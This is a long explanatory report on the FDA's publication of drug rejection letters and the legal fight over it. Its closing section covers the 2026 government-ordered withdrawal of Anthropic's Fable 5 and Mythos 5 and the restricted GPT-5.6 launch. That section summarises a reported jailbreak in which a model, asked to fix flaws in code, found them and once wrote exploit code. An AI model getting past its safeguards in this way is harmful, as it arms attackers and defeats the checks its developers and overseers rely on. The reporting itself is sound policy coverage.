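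Corcept's description of the rejection as a surprise was misleading because it didn't mention the FDA's warnings, but those warnings don't prove that the company lied. Choudhury wrote that the FDA had warned Corcept not to submit its application, but in the milder passages quoted from the letter, the agency warned it to expect problems rather than advising it not to apply. Corcept's main trial had succeeded, so the company might sincerely have hoped to persuade the reviewers.

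In February a pension fund sued Corcept in a federal court in California. The fund alleged that the company had told investors it had "powerful evidence" for the drug while knowing of the FDA's repeated concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corcept Investor Sues Over High Cortisol Drug's FDA Rejection* (2026). Before September 2025, shareholders in such a case would have found it much harder to learn what the FDA had told the company.

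### Replimune's RP1

Replimune's RP1 is an engineered virus that attacks tumours. The company wanted to sell it for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, alongside the existing drug nivolumab. It relied on the IGNYTE trial, in which tumours responded in 34% of patients whose cancer had progressed on earlier treatment.

When the FDA first rejected RP1 in July 2025, Replimune disclosed the central objections. Ryan (2025) reported in *RP1 Plus Nivolumab Receives CRL for Advanced Melanoma* that the agency did not consider the IGNYTE trial adequate and well-controlled and thought its patients too varied. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the company complained that the FDA had not raised these issues during its earlier reviews. Twenty-two experts involved in the trial then publicly defended its design. BioSpace found that most of the letter's details were already known by the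 time the FDA published it in September.

The FDA rejected Replimune's application a second time in April 2026. This time it published the letter before the company had issued a statement, after the stock market closed on the Friday when the decision was due. Replimune therefore had to respond to reasons that the public could already read. Oncology Pipeline's *Replimune's fight with the FDA deepens* linked the FDA's approach to its wish to stop companies from playing down its concerns.

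The letter also said that the FDA had appointed a new team for the second review, to "maintain objectivity and account for potential bias" in the first, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy*. A company would not normally have been able to tell the public this with any authority. Replimune gave a different explanation, claiming that the first team had suggested RP1 could win approval and that the agency's leaders had overruled the team. It also accused the FDA of "inconsistent communication".

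The published letter cannot settle that argument, because a rejection letter gives the agency's final position and may not mention earlier disagreement among its staff. The two sides also interpret the FDA's earlier guidance differently, and readers would need records of the meetings to tell who is right. The FDA later accepted a third submission for review, Dermatology Times reported.

### Did investors gain more than patients?

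Turow told BioSpace that "the biggest beneficiaries of this transparency are investors". She thought the FDA had decided to fill the gaps in what companies tell their shareholders, and that this was slightly outside the job of a public health agency. Scott Gottlieb had similarly written in 2019 that publication would need a strong public health rationale and "not just investor thesis".

The evidence so far mostly supports Turow. Corcept's shareholders learned something they would not otherwise have known, and the share price shows they thought it mattered. Investors also have analysts who can read a technical letter within minutes, and speed is worth much more to investors than to most other readers. If the FDA had published only to help doctors and developers, it could have spent a few weeks consulting each company about redactions and still achieved nearly all of the benefit.

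Turow thinks small companies are hurt most, because they can no longer control how investors first hear the details of a rejection. Steven Grossman, the regulatory consultant, thinks they might also benefit, because a company whose letter becomes public while it is still working on the drug may be able to "crowd-source advice" from outsiders.

Other developers should also benefit, though nobody has measured how much. Former FDA reviewers told Turow they welcomed publication because they had felt they were repeating the same advice to one company after another. The benefit may be modest, since two decades of published assessments in Europe have not changed the main cause of failure there. Trials also take years, so a company that learns from a letter published in 2025 may not apply for approval until well into the 2030s.

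Publishing the letters benefits patients, but unevenly. The families of boys with Duchenne could read that deramiocel's first trial had failed on its main measure, and then read Capricor's answer. Elamipretide is perhaps a better example. It is for Barth syndrome, an extremely rare genetic disorder that weakens the muscles and heart, and Stealth had not explained the FDA's specific concerns. For these families, the details in the letter were more hopeful than the bare news of a rejection. The FDA recognised the need for a treatment and had suggested applying for accelerated approval, a faster route, based on the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee. Stealth had resubmitted in August, before the FDA published the letter.

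The FDA writes its rejection letters for a company's specialists, and most patients would struggle with their discussions of endpoints and statistical plans. Adding a plain-language summary like the EMA's to each letter could help patients much more than releasing the letter a few days sooner.

Publishing rejection letters can benefit patients as well as investors. Patients and their families read the same press releases as shareholders, and a company that knows its letter will be published has reason to be more candid with both. Investors were the first to benefit measurably, because share prices respond within hours and there is no comparable daily figure for how well patients understand a drug's prospects.

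## The legal challenge, the pause and the proposed rule, April to December 2026

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition asking the FDA to change how it publishes rejection letters for unapproved drugs. A citizen petition is a formal request that the FDA take, change or stop an action. Anyone can file one on almost any subject, so most attract little attention. Covington filed this one (docket FDA-2026-P-4369) on behalf of "an individual pharmaceutical company" that it did not name. Within days of receiving it, the FDA stopped posting new letters.

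The petition first asks the FDA to follow an existing procedure before it publishes a rejection letter on its own initiative. Dickos and Butler (2026) explain in *CRL Release Update* that the FDA already uses this procedure when someone requests a record that may contain a company's confidential information. The agency tells the company what it plans to release, and the company can object. If they still disagree, the company has a few days to ask a court to block the release. Under the petition's proposal, the company would have ten days to contest publication, according to BioSpace.

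This seems fair, because the FDA currently warns a company before sending such a record to a single journalist but not before publishing a rejection letter.

By the end, though, the petition asks for much more. It calls publication unlawful, says the FDA "should immediately cease publishing" the letters, and presents advance notice as the minimum the agency should do. It also reserves the company's other rights, presumably including the right to sue. Dickos and Butler, who are lawyers, thought many of its arguments could easily be used in a lawsuit against the agency.

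### Whether publication is lawful

The petition's best legal argument concerns applications that were not already public, because the FDA's regulations forbid it to reveal them. Covington counted 127 rejection letters for unapproved drugs in the FDA's database, at least 36 of them for applications that had not been public before. The FDA cannot defend these disclosures by citing the benefits of openness, because the regulations make no exception for such benefits.

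Hogan Lovells had raised the same problem after finding a similar proportion of such cases in the September 2025 release, but the FDA apparently continued to reveal secret applications.

A second argument rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. An agency can change a settled policy, but it has to acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider the people who relied on the old policy. According to the petition, the FDA did none of these things. If the change amounts to rewriting a regulation, the agency must also publish a proposal and invite comments first. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry conference in June that publication breaks the FDA's own regulations and that the agency consulted nobody beforehand, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Expert*.

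The FDA can reply that it gave its reasons when it released the letters and pointed to the executive order on releasing scientific information. But an executive order does not repeal a regulation, and listing the benefits of openness does not explain why the old reasons for confidentiality no longer hold. The agency could also argue that its own letters are not part of the company's application, but that would not justify revealing the existence of the 36 applications.

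The petition seems to be right about those 36 letters. The case is less clear for the other 91, because the public already knew about the applications. The FDA could have reduced its legal risk considerably by holding back letters about secret applications until it had changed the rule.

The petition also argues, on constitutional grounds, that publishing a trade secret would amount to taking the company's property. It does not allege that the FDA has published one.

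One of the petition's own figures supports the FDA's position. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*, Covington found that the public had not known about the rejection in at least 61 of the 127 cases. Subtracting the 36 secret applications leaves about 25 drugs, more than a quarter of those with publicly known applications, whose rejections were undisclosed. The FDA says it wants to end this kind of nondisclosure.

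The FDA had also shown some doubt about its authority before the petition. In its budget request of 3 April, it asked Congress to amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that it could disclose "information on deficiencies in safety and efficacy data" for rejected drugs, as quoted by BioSpace. The request did not mention manufacturing faults, which the agency mostly redacts anyway. Amanda Conti, an analyst at the research firm AgencyIQ, told the June conference that the FDA might be worried that it lacks authority to release letters before approval.

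An agency that expects lawsuits has reason to ask for a clearer law even if it thinks it would win. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, which supports publication, took a similar view in March. CSPI (2026) made 32 recommendations for a more open FDA, including the release of rejection letters, and thought that none definitely required a new statute but that 16 would benefit from one.

### Who owns the contents of a rejection letter

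The petition says that in almost half of the letters the FDA "did not redact substantive deficiency information". It says that in four of them the agency left in detailed clinical criticism that would be valuable to competitors. It argues that a rival that learns why a trial design failed gets a "roadmap" to approval without paying for the trial and error. The FDA had promoted the letters as a way for developers to avoid common missteps, and the petition treats this as an admission that the letters help competitors.

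In *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, Adam Kroetsch (who writes as learninghealthadam) replies that the letters are useful because they reveal the FDA's reasoning, which the company does not own. The petition already argues that the agency's advice is "inextricably linked" to the confidential information in the application, and Kroetsch admits that this might be right.

Kroetsch explains that the FDA works out many of its standards one application at a time. If a company asks a hypothetical question about policy, the agency often calls it a "review issue", meaning that it cannot answer until it has seen all the evidence. Decisions on individual drugs therefore work like case law, and the FDA's general guidance is often too broad to replace them. Kroetsch sees this as a reason to publish, because developers have to follow these precedents and large companies with a long history of FDA correspondence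 can consult more of them than new companies can. This is a good argument for changing confidentiality law, but it does not show that the present law allows publication.

The petition's examples are weaker than its general argument. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* examines one of them, the letter to Stealth BioTherapeutics about elamipretide, the drug for Barth syndrome. The petition objected that the FDA had discussed the p-values from Stealth's placebo-controlled trial and had criticised a second study, which compared treated patients with untreated people from outside the study. The FDA thought the two groups might not be comparable and found fault with the statistical method Stealth used to adjust for their differences.

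The p-values were 0.97 and 0.89, far from statistical significance. The newsletter argues that no company can own the idea that such numbers mean failure. This is true but slightly beside the point, because a company would want to hide that its own trial produced them. The newsletter's better argument is that the FDA had posted more than 200 pages about elamipretide before an advisory committee discussed the drug, and it is hard to see what a ten-page letter could add that would hurt the company.

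A commenter on the newsletter suggested a harder case. Suppose a company is developing the first drug of its kind and the FDA gives an opinion on a new biomarker, a laboratory measure that might stand in for patients' health. If nobody has published anything on the question, a competitor could learn something valuable from the opinion, to the first company's disadvantage. The FDA could redact such passages and still leave routine statistical criticism readable.

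Both sides accept that the letters would speed up competitors' work, so the practical question is whether this would discourage companies from being the first to develop a drug. Kroetsch says little research applies directly, but he would be very surprised if publication reduced innovation overall, because the first company keeps its patents, manufacturing knowledge and data exclusivity (a period in which rivals cannot rely on its trial results to win approval).

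He also points out that much of the "trial and error" in the petition's argument consists of experiments on people, who would be taking risks to repeat a known mistake. This seems the most persuasive reply to the petition. The government faced objections similar to the petition's when it created ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry of trials, and decided that those objections did not outweigh the interests of the people in the trials.

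The petition also warns that a published letter could make a drug's prospects look worse than they are. Patients might distrust a drug that the FDA later approves, and investors might lose interest, leading a company to abandon a drug it could have fixed. Kroetsch rejects the first worry and does not think the public should go without true information just because some people may misread it. The second worry is more serious for a small company. The company can publish its own reply, as Capricor did, but the reply may reach fewer people than the letter.

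### Less open discussions with the FDA

Temkin told the June conference that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from the open discussions that companies used to have with FDA staff. She said companies had become more worried about what their meeting minutes would record. She asked what would stop the FDA from disclosing other parts of an application if it could suddenly publish rejection letters.

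If she is right, patients could lose more from this than from any leaked business information. Companies meet the FDA partly to find out, before they enrol anyone, whether a planned trial could support approval. A company that hides its doubts about the design will get worse advice, and the trial may fail for a reason the FDA could have spotted.

So far, however, this is one lawyer's impression. Companies also have a strong reason to keep talking to the FDA, because a weakness they conceal before applying may later appear in a rejection letter. Companies still seek the EMA's help during development after two decades of publication in Europe, although nobody has measured whether they speak less freely.

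The fear is mostly about meeting minutes. A new regulation could let the FDA publish rejection letters while protecting the minutes, which would address much of Temkin's concern. Without the minutes, however, outsiders still could not settle disputes like Replimune's over the FDA's earlier advice.

### The work of redaction

Scott Gottlieb blamed a staff shortage for the FDA's failure to publish the letters while he was commissioner, and the shortage is unlikely to have eased. Bilodeau (2026) reported in November, in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before. Reviewers who help to redact letters have less time to review drugs.

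But the number of new letters is small. The batch the FDA posted in July 2026 covered eleven weeks and contained 14 or 16 letters, fewer than two a week. The agency also publishes a letter if it later approves the drug, so for many letters, early publication mostly means doing the same redaction sooner.

Publishing older letters and redacting consistently would take more work. In an October column in Life Science Leader, Josh Morrison, the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, asked whether AI-assisted redaction could make publication faster and more consistent. Software could probably help staff treat similar passages alike, but someone would still need to check the result, because whether a detail is confidential may depend on what the company has already made public. The petition notes that FDA employees who release protected information can face criminal penalties.

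The petition claims that giving companies notice would reduce the burden on FDA staff. Dickos and Butler doubt this, because staff would still have to propose the redactions and then discuss them with the company. They do think the redactions would be more accurate, since the company knows which details it has kept private.

### How a notice procedure might work

Kroetsch worries that companies would use a notice procedure to remove the most useful parts of the letters. The FDA's reasoning about trial design is what other developers most want to read, and by the petition's logic it is also what a company should fight hardest to redact. A company that lost the argument could sue before the letter came out, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit would delay its release. Dickos and Butler note, however, that a company trying to hide the existence of its application would have trouble doing so through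 a public lawsuit.

Gabriela Lenarczyk and her co-authors propose a way to avoid some of these problems in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which Craven described in August. Their proposal draws on the practice of the EMA, which asks companies to justify each redaction but makes the final decision itself. In an interview with Craven, Lenarczyk suggested that companies should identify each passage they want redacted by page and line and explain why it is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The table compares the proposal with the petition and with what the FDA has done since September 2025.

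| | FDA practice | Petition | Lenarczyk and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's part in redaction | None | Can object to what the FDA plans to release | Must justify each redaction it wants |
| Who decides | FDA | FDA, but the company has time to go to court first | FDA |
| Time limit | "Promptly", with no fixed date | Ten days for the company to object | A fixed deadline for publication |
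| Plain summary | None | Not part of the request | A short, neutral one, at least when redactions make a letter unreadable |

The paper also recommends written redaction standards, a log of updates to the database, and consistent labels to make the letters easier to search and compare. Lenarczyk thinks these are mainly questions of workflow and resources. She expects older letters about withdrawn or abandoned applications to take more work, so the paper proposes a pilot starting with the original applications of greatest public interest.

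A fixed deadline matters most, because otherwise a company could delay publication by disputing every line. Even a ten-day notice period has a drawback, since the public may have only the company's account of the rejection until it ends. But the letter to Corcept still changed investors' minds a month after the rejection, so ten days seems a short wait for fewer mistakes.

### The pause from April to July

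The FDA stopped publishing the letters without announcing it. Fierce Biotech later found that the last letter posted before the pause, a rejection of an AbbVie botulinum toxin product, was dated 22 April, two days after the petition. A week after that date, Dickos and Butler still believed releases were continuing "at a steady clip".

Marty Makary, who had championed the policy, left the FDA in May, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. The pause had begun while Makary was still in charge, so his departure does not explain it.

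In early July, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, confirmed to Fierce Biotech that the FDA had "temporarily paused" publication in April, after the petition, and was considering what to do next. The agency had not posted its rejection of a gout drug from Sobi in late June. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026), published on 8 July, reported the pause and the government's plan for a new rule to give the policy a legal basis.

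Two days later the FDA started publishing again. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported 14 new letters on 10 July, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16. The oldest was dated 23 April, the day after the AbbVie letter, so the FDA seems to have resumed where it left off. The most recent letter rejected a cancer drug combination from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics, and Hengrui announced the rejection the same day.

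The department told BioCentury that the release showed its "steadfast commitment to transparency". That does little to explain the three-month pause, or why the FDA was now willing to publish without settling the petition's objections. The new letters were less revealing than some earlier ones. According to PharmaVoice, most cited product quality and manufacturing facilities, the subjects on which the FDA redacts most heavily.

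The database was still growing in the summer. IntuitionLabs (2026) counted 458 records in it on 13 August, covering letters for both approved and unapproved drugs.

### The planned rule

By July, the FDA had listed a rule among those it planned to propose, with a target date of October 2026, but it had not yet proposed the rule, as some news reports that month said it had. According to RAPS, the rule would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the commissioner to release rejection letters, including the "not approvable" letters that the agency sent before 2008. It would also end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential commercial information.

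These changes would remove the petition's best argument. Revealing an application would no longer break the FDA's regulations, and inviting comments would answer the complaint that the agency had consulted nobody. The FDA would still have to obey the statutes that protect trade secrets and other business information, which is one reason to ask Congress for explicit authority as well.

The rule would let the commissioner publish letters. EU law requires publication, but the published description of the rule does not say that it would. A commissioner with wide discretion could stop publishing, or publish only some companies' letters. Selective publication would be unfair to companies and would give researchers a distorted record of why drugs fail. A rule that required publication within a fixed time, with defined exceptions, would avoid both problems and be harder for a later commissioner to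 abandon.

RAPS warned that agencies often miss the target dates for planned rules, sometimes by years. The FDA appears not to have published its proposal by early December. After publishing it, the agency must take comments and respond to them before issuing a final rule, so the present regulations are likely to stay in force until at least well into 2027.

On 2 October the agency set out its wider plans in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which it calls a transparency roadmap. Acting chief of staff Lowell Zeta, who wrote it, put rejection letters first among the agency's achievements and priorities. He said the FDA wanted to "maximize disclosure" while protecting intellectual property, and again cited the agency's 2015 study of press releases.

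The FDA also had to respond to the citizen petition within 180 days, a deadline that fell on 17 October according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026). The agency can meet the deadline with an interim reply explaining why it needs more time, and Dickos and Butler describe it as notoriously slow to answer petitions. It does not appear to have given this one a substantive answer.

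### Where publication stands in December 2026

On 12 November Liu reported that the FDA appeared to have paused publication again. But by 2 December the agency had posted its letters to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor, according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*. Summit's letter was dated 13 November and Capricor's was sent about a week later, so the FDA published both within three weeks of issuing them.

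The FDA is therefore publishing at least some rejection letters for unapproved drugs, under the same regulations that, according to the petition, forbid it. It is unclear whether the agency has gone back to publishing all of them. It may have fallen behind in the autumn and begun to catch up, as it did in July, or it may be choosing which letters to publish. Summit and Capricor had both announced their rejections, so the letters did not reveal applications that had been secret. Both rejections had also attracted wide attention, and the FDA was in a public dispute with Capricor, which gave the agency a clear interest in readers seeing its side.

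Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart, because they do not know how many rejection letters the FDA has sent. The agency could settle the matter by regularly publishing that number, without naming any drug or company.

### Summit's announcement and its letter

Summit wanted to sell the antibody ivonescimab for use with chemotherapy against lung cancers that have a mutation in the EGFR gene. The drug blocks two proteins, one that tumours use to hold back the immune system and one that helps them grow blood vessels. China approved it in 2024.

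Summit announced the rejection on Sunday 15 November, two days after the date of the letter. secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026), an automated summary of Summit's SEC filing, reports that the drug lengthened progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, in its main trial, HARMONi. Patients on the drug also tended to live longer overall, but that difference was not statistically significant. According to the summary, the FDA told Summit that without a significant benefit in overall survival, the company had not provided substantial evidence that the drug works.

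Summit also reported an analysis with longer follow-up, in which the risk of death at any given time was 24% lower with ivonescimab. The company had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the original one. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, described the FDA as refusing to overlook the first result. Safety does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since doctors attributed four deaths to treatment among patients on ivonescimab and five among those on placebo.

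Summit was therefore open about the main reason for its rejection, much more so than Capricor had been about its first one. Hobbs objected to how Summit presented it. Summit pointed out in its announcement that no approved treatment for these patients has shown a significant survival benefit, which Hobbs took as a hint that the FDA had raised its standard. He read the letters to both companies as showing that the FDA usually states its warnings and suggested ways forward clearly. If Summit had received such warnings, its announcement resembles Corcept's, which gave the reason for the rejection but not the FDA's earlier doubts.

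Summit may also have said too little about where it tested the drug. Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026) says that the FDA rejected the drug over geography as well as survival. The FDA was presumably unsure whether results from patients in Asia would hold for Americans. The summary of Summit's filing lists no such objection, but it does say that the later survival result was the same in Asian and Western patients, which seems to respond to that concern. The summary is automated and could easily have missed the objection, so this is only weak evidence that Summit left it out.

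The effect of publishing the letter is hard to judge from Summit's share price. The shares fell 10% on the Monday morning after the company announced the rejection, according to MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026), so investors had reacted before they could read the letter. On 30 November, around the time the letter appeared, Summit released results from another large trial, so any later movement in the price could reflect the letter or the results.

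The new trial tested ivonescimab as a first treatment for squamous lung cancer, another form of the disease. Among 603 patients, half of those on ivonescimab and chemotherapy went at least 10.4 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 6.4 months for those on chemotherapy and the standard drug, Keytruda. About 60% of the patients came from North America and Europe, which should reduce any concern about geography. But the difference in overall survival was again not yet statistically significant. Investors and patients who know why the FDA rejected the first application can see that even this impressive result may not be enough for approval.

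## Blocked and delayed AI releases in 2026 and the reasons made public

In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch, although no American statute requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. Both companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The government published nothing like an FDA rejection letter in either case, so most of what the public knows about its reasons comes from the companies or from leaked letters.

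### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable beforehand and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

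On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for government records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the shutdown came ninety minutes after the directive.

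Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department does not publish these letters and has often sent them to firms selling semiconductors to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

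Both grounds are open to doubt. The department advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and customers use Anthropic's models remotely. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

The government did not publish the letter, and journalists who obtained copies gave different accounts of it. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by News Times (2026), that Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". Reuters reported that he had acted because officials feared that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named the type of risk the regulation covers but not the evidence for it. This reading fits Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable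 5* (2026), which said that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had given the company evidence only verbally.

Anthropic gave the first specific explanation on the day of the order. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Someone had asked Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that the technique came from researchers at Amazon, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

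Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit code, which many readers would consider the most serious part of the finding. The company may not have had all the facts on the first day, although it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. When it later disclosed the code, it also reported that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

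Anthropic's account is unusually detailed, and outsiders could check parts of it by testing the other models, but it is still a company's account of the case against its own product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, though it is unclear how much of the government's evidence they had seen.

### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps, again by private letter. On 26 June Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards but gave no details, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. An annex named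 the partners, whom Anthropic described only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy complained that neither the names nor the selection criteria were public.

On 30 June the department removed the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw, gave more detail. According to DW, he lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He kept the right to reimpose controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

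Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments on the same day. These included earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. The public could learn roughly what Anthropic had promised, but not which promises the government had insisted on.

The company also trained a new filter, which it said blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing unit, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought the old safeguards were strong, even though a weakness in them had apparently led to the order.

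CAISI does not appear to have published its assessment, which could have cleared this up. Officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described by Gizmodo.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that members asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the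 order and that the rules did not require them to.

According to Kessler's testimony, the government says it made its own assessment, which the public learned only because members of Congress asked. Kessler did not say what the assessors found or how their findings fitted with the praise that Anthropic attributed to CAISI.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)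 reported. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview, according to The Decoder.

Fortune (2026) noted that, in contrast to Anthropic's position, the government did not publicly invoke any legal power and OpenAI described its decision as voluntary. But OpenAI made that decision two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic order was an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony partly supports this. When a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

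OpenAI disclosed the delay in its launch announcement, saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*). Altman called this "bad news" on social media. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

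Neither OpenAI nor the government explained what worried officials about the model. Axios, citing an unnamed source, attributed the request to "security concerns". OpenAI's announcement described stronger protections against misuse, including for cyberattacks, but did not identify a weakness that the government wanted fixed. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, but neither side seems to have explained what had changed. The public learned about as much as it would from a drug company that announced a rejection letter without giving any of the FDA's reasons.

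### The framework for access before release

The White House made these requests while building a more regular process. On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to create a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. A developer would ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer would give the government access up to 30 days before anyone else. The two sides would also choose trusted partners to receive the model early.

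The order left the definition of a covered model to a classified process, with benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the order cites none.

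An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was finished but declined to describe it, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The next day the administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish the text, Semafor reported. Some in the industry worried that other developers would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

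Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the August meetings. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Under the executive order, it should also set rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property while the government has a model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

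A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that even the companies that took part had trouble consulting the rules and were essentially relying on memory. Its sources also said the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, lists basic matters that were still unresolved in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating developer may share a model with foreign governments.

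### The lawsuit for the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them.

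The government handed over 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the result as "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 remaining records, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The table's descriptions of the records come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

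| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privileged advice or deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same statute, and confidential commercial information |

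The national security exemption covers only records that the government has properly classified, and in August the official implied that the framework was unclassified. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless officials have since classified the framework or decided that parts of it reveal something secret. The letter to Protect Democracy warns of "grave damage to national security", but no court appears to have ruled on whether that warning is justified.

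The government also cites Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, to withhold the names of the trusted partners. Companies would invoke the same exemption to keep rejection letters secret. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A developer might well suffer if rivals could read its customer list, but the names also reveal the government's own decision about who could use a powerful model before everyone else.

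The messages' dates show that officials were still clearing partners for early access on 17 September. Nobody outside the process can tell which models the messages were about or whether the review delayed any of them. If a developer quietly changed or postponed a model after an unfavourable review, the public would probably never find out.

### Delays that companies chose

Companies can also hold models back voluntarily. The Information reported that Anthropic shared an earlier version of Mythos with selected partners instead of the public in April 2026, and that OpenAI did the same with a model in June. Anthropic said Mythos's hacking abilities made a wide release too risky. But the White House also intervened over Mythos, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described this as an informal request with no specific legal authority. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell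 whether a company held a model back out of its own caution or because of official pressure.

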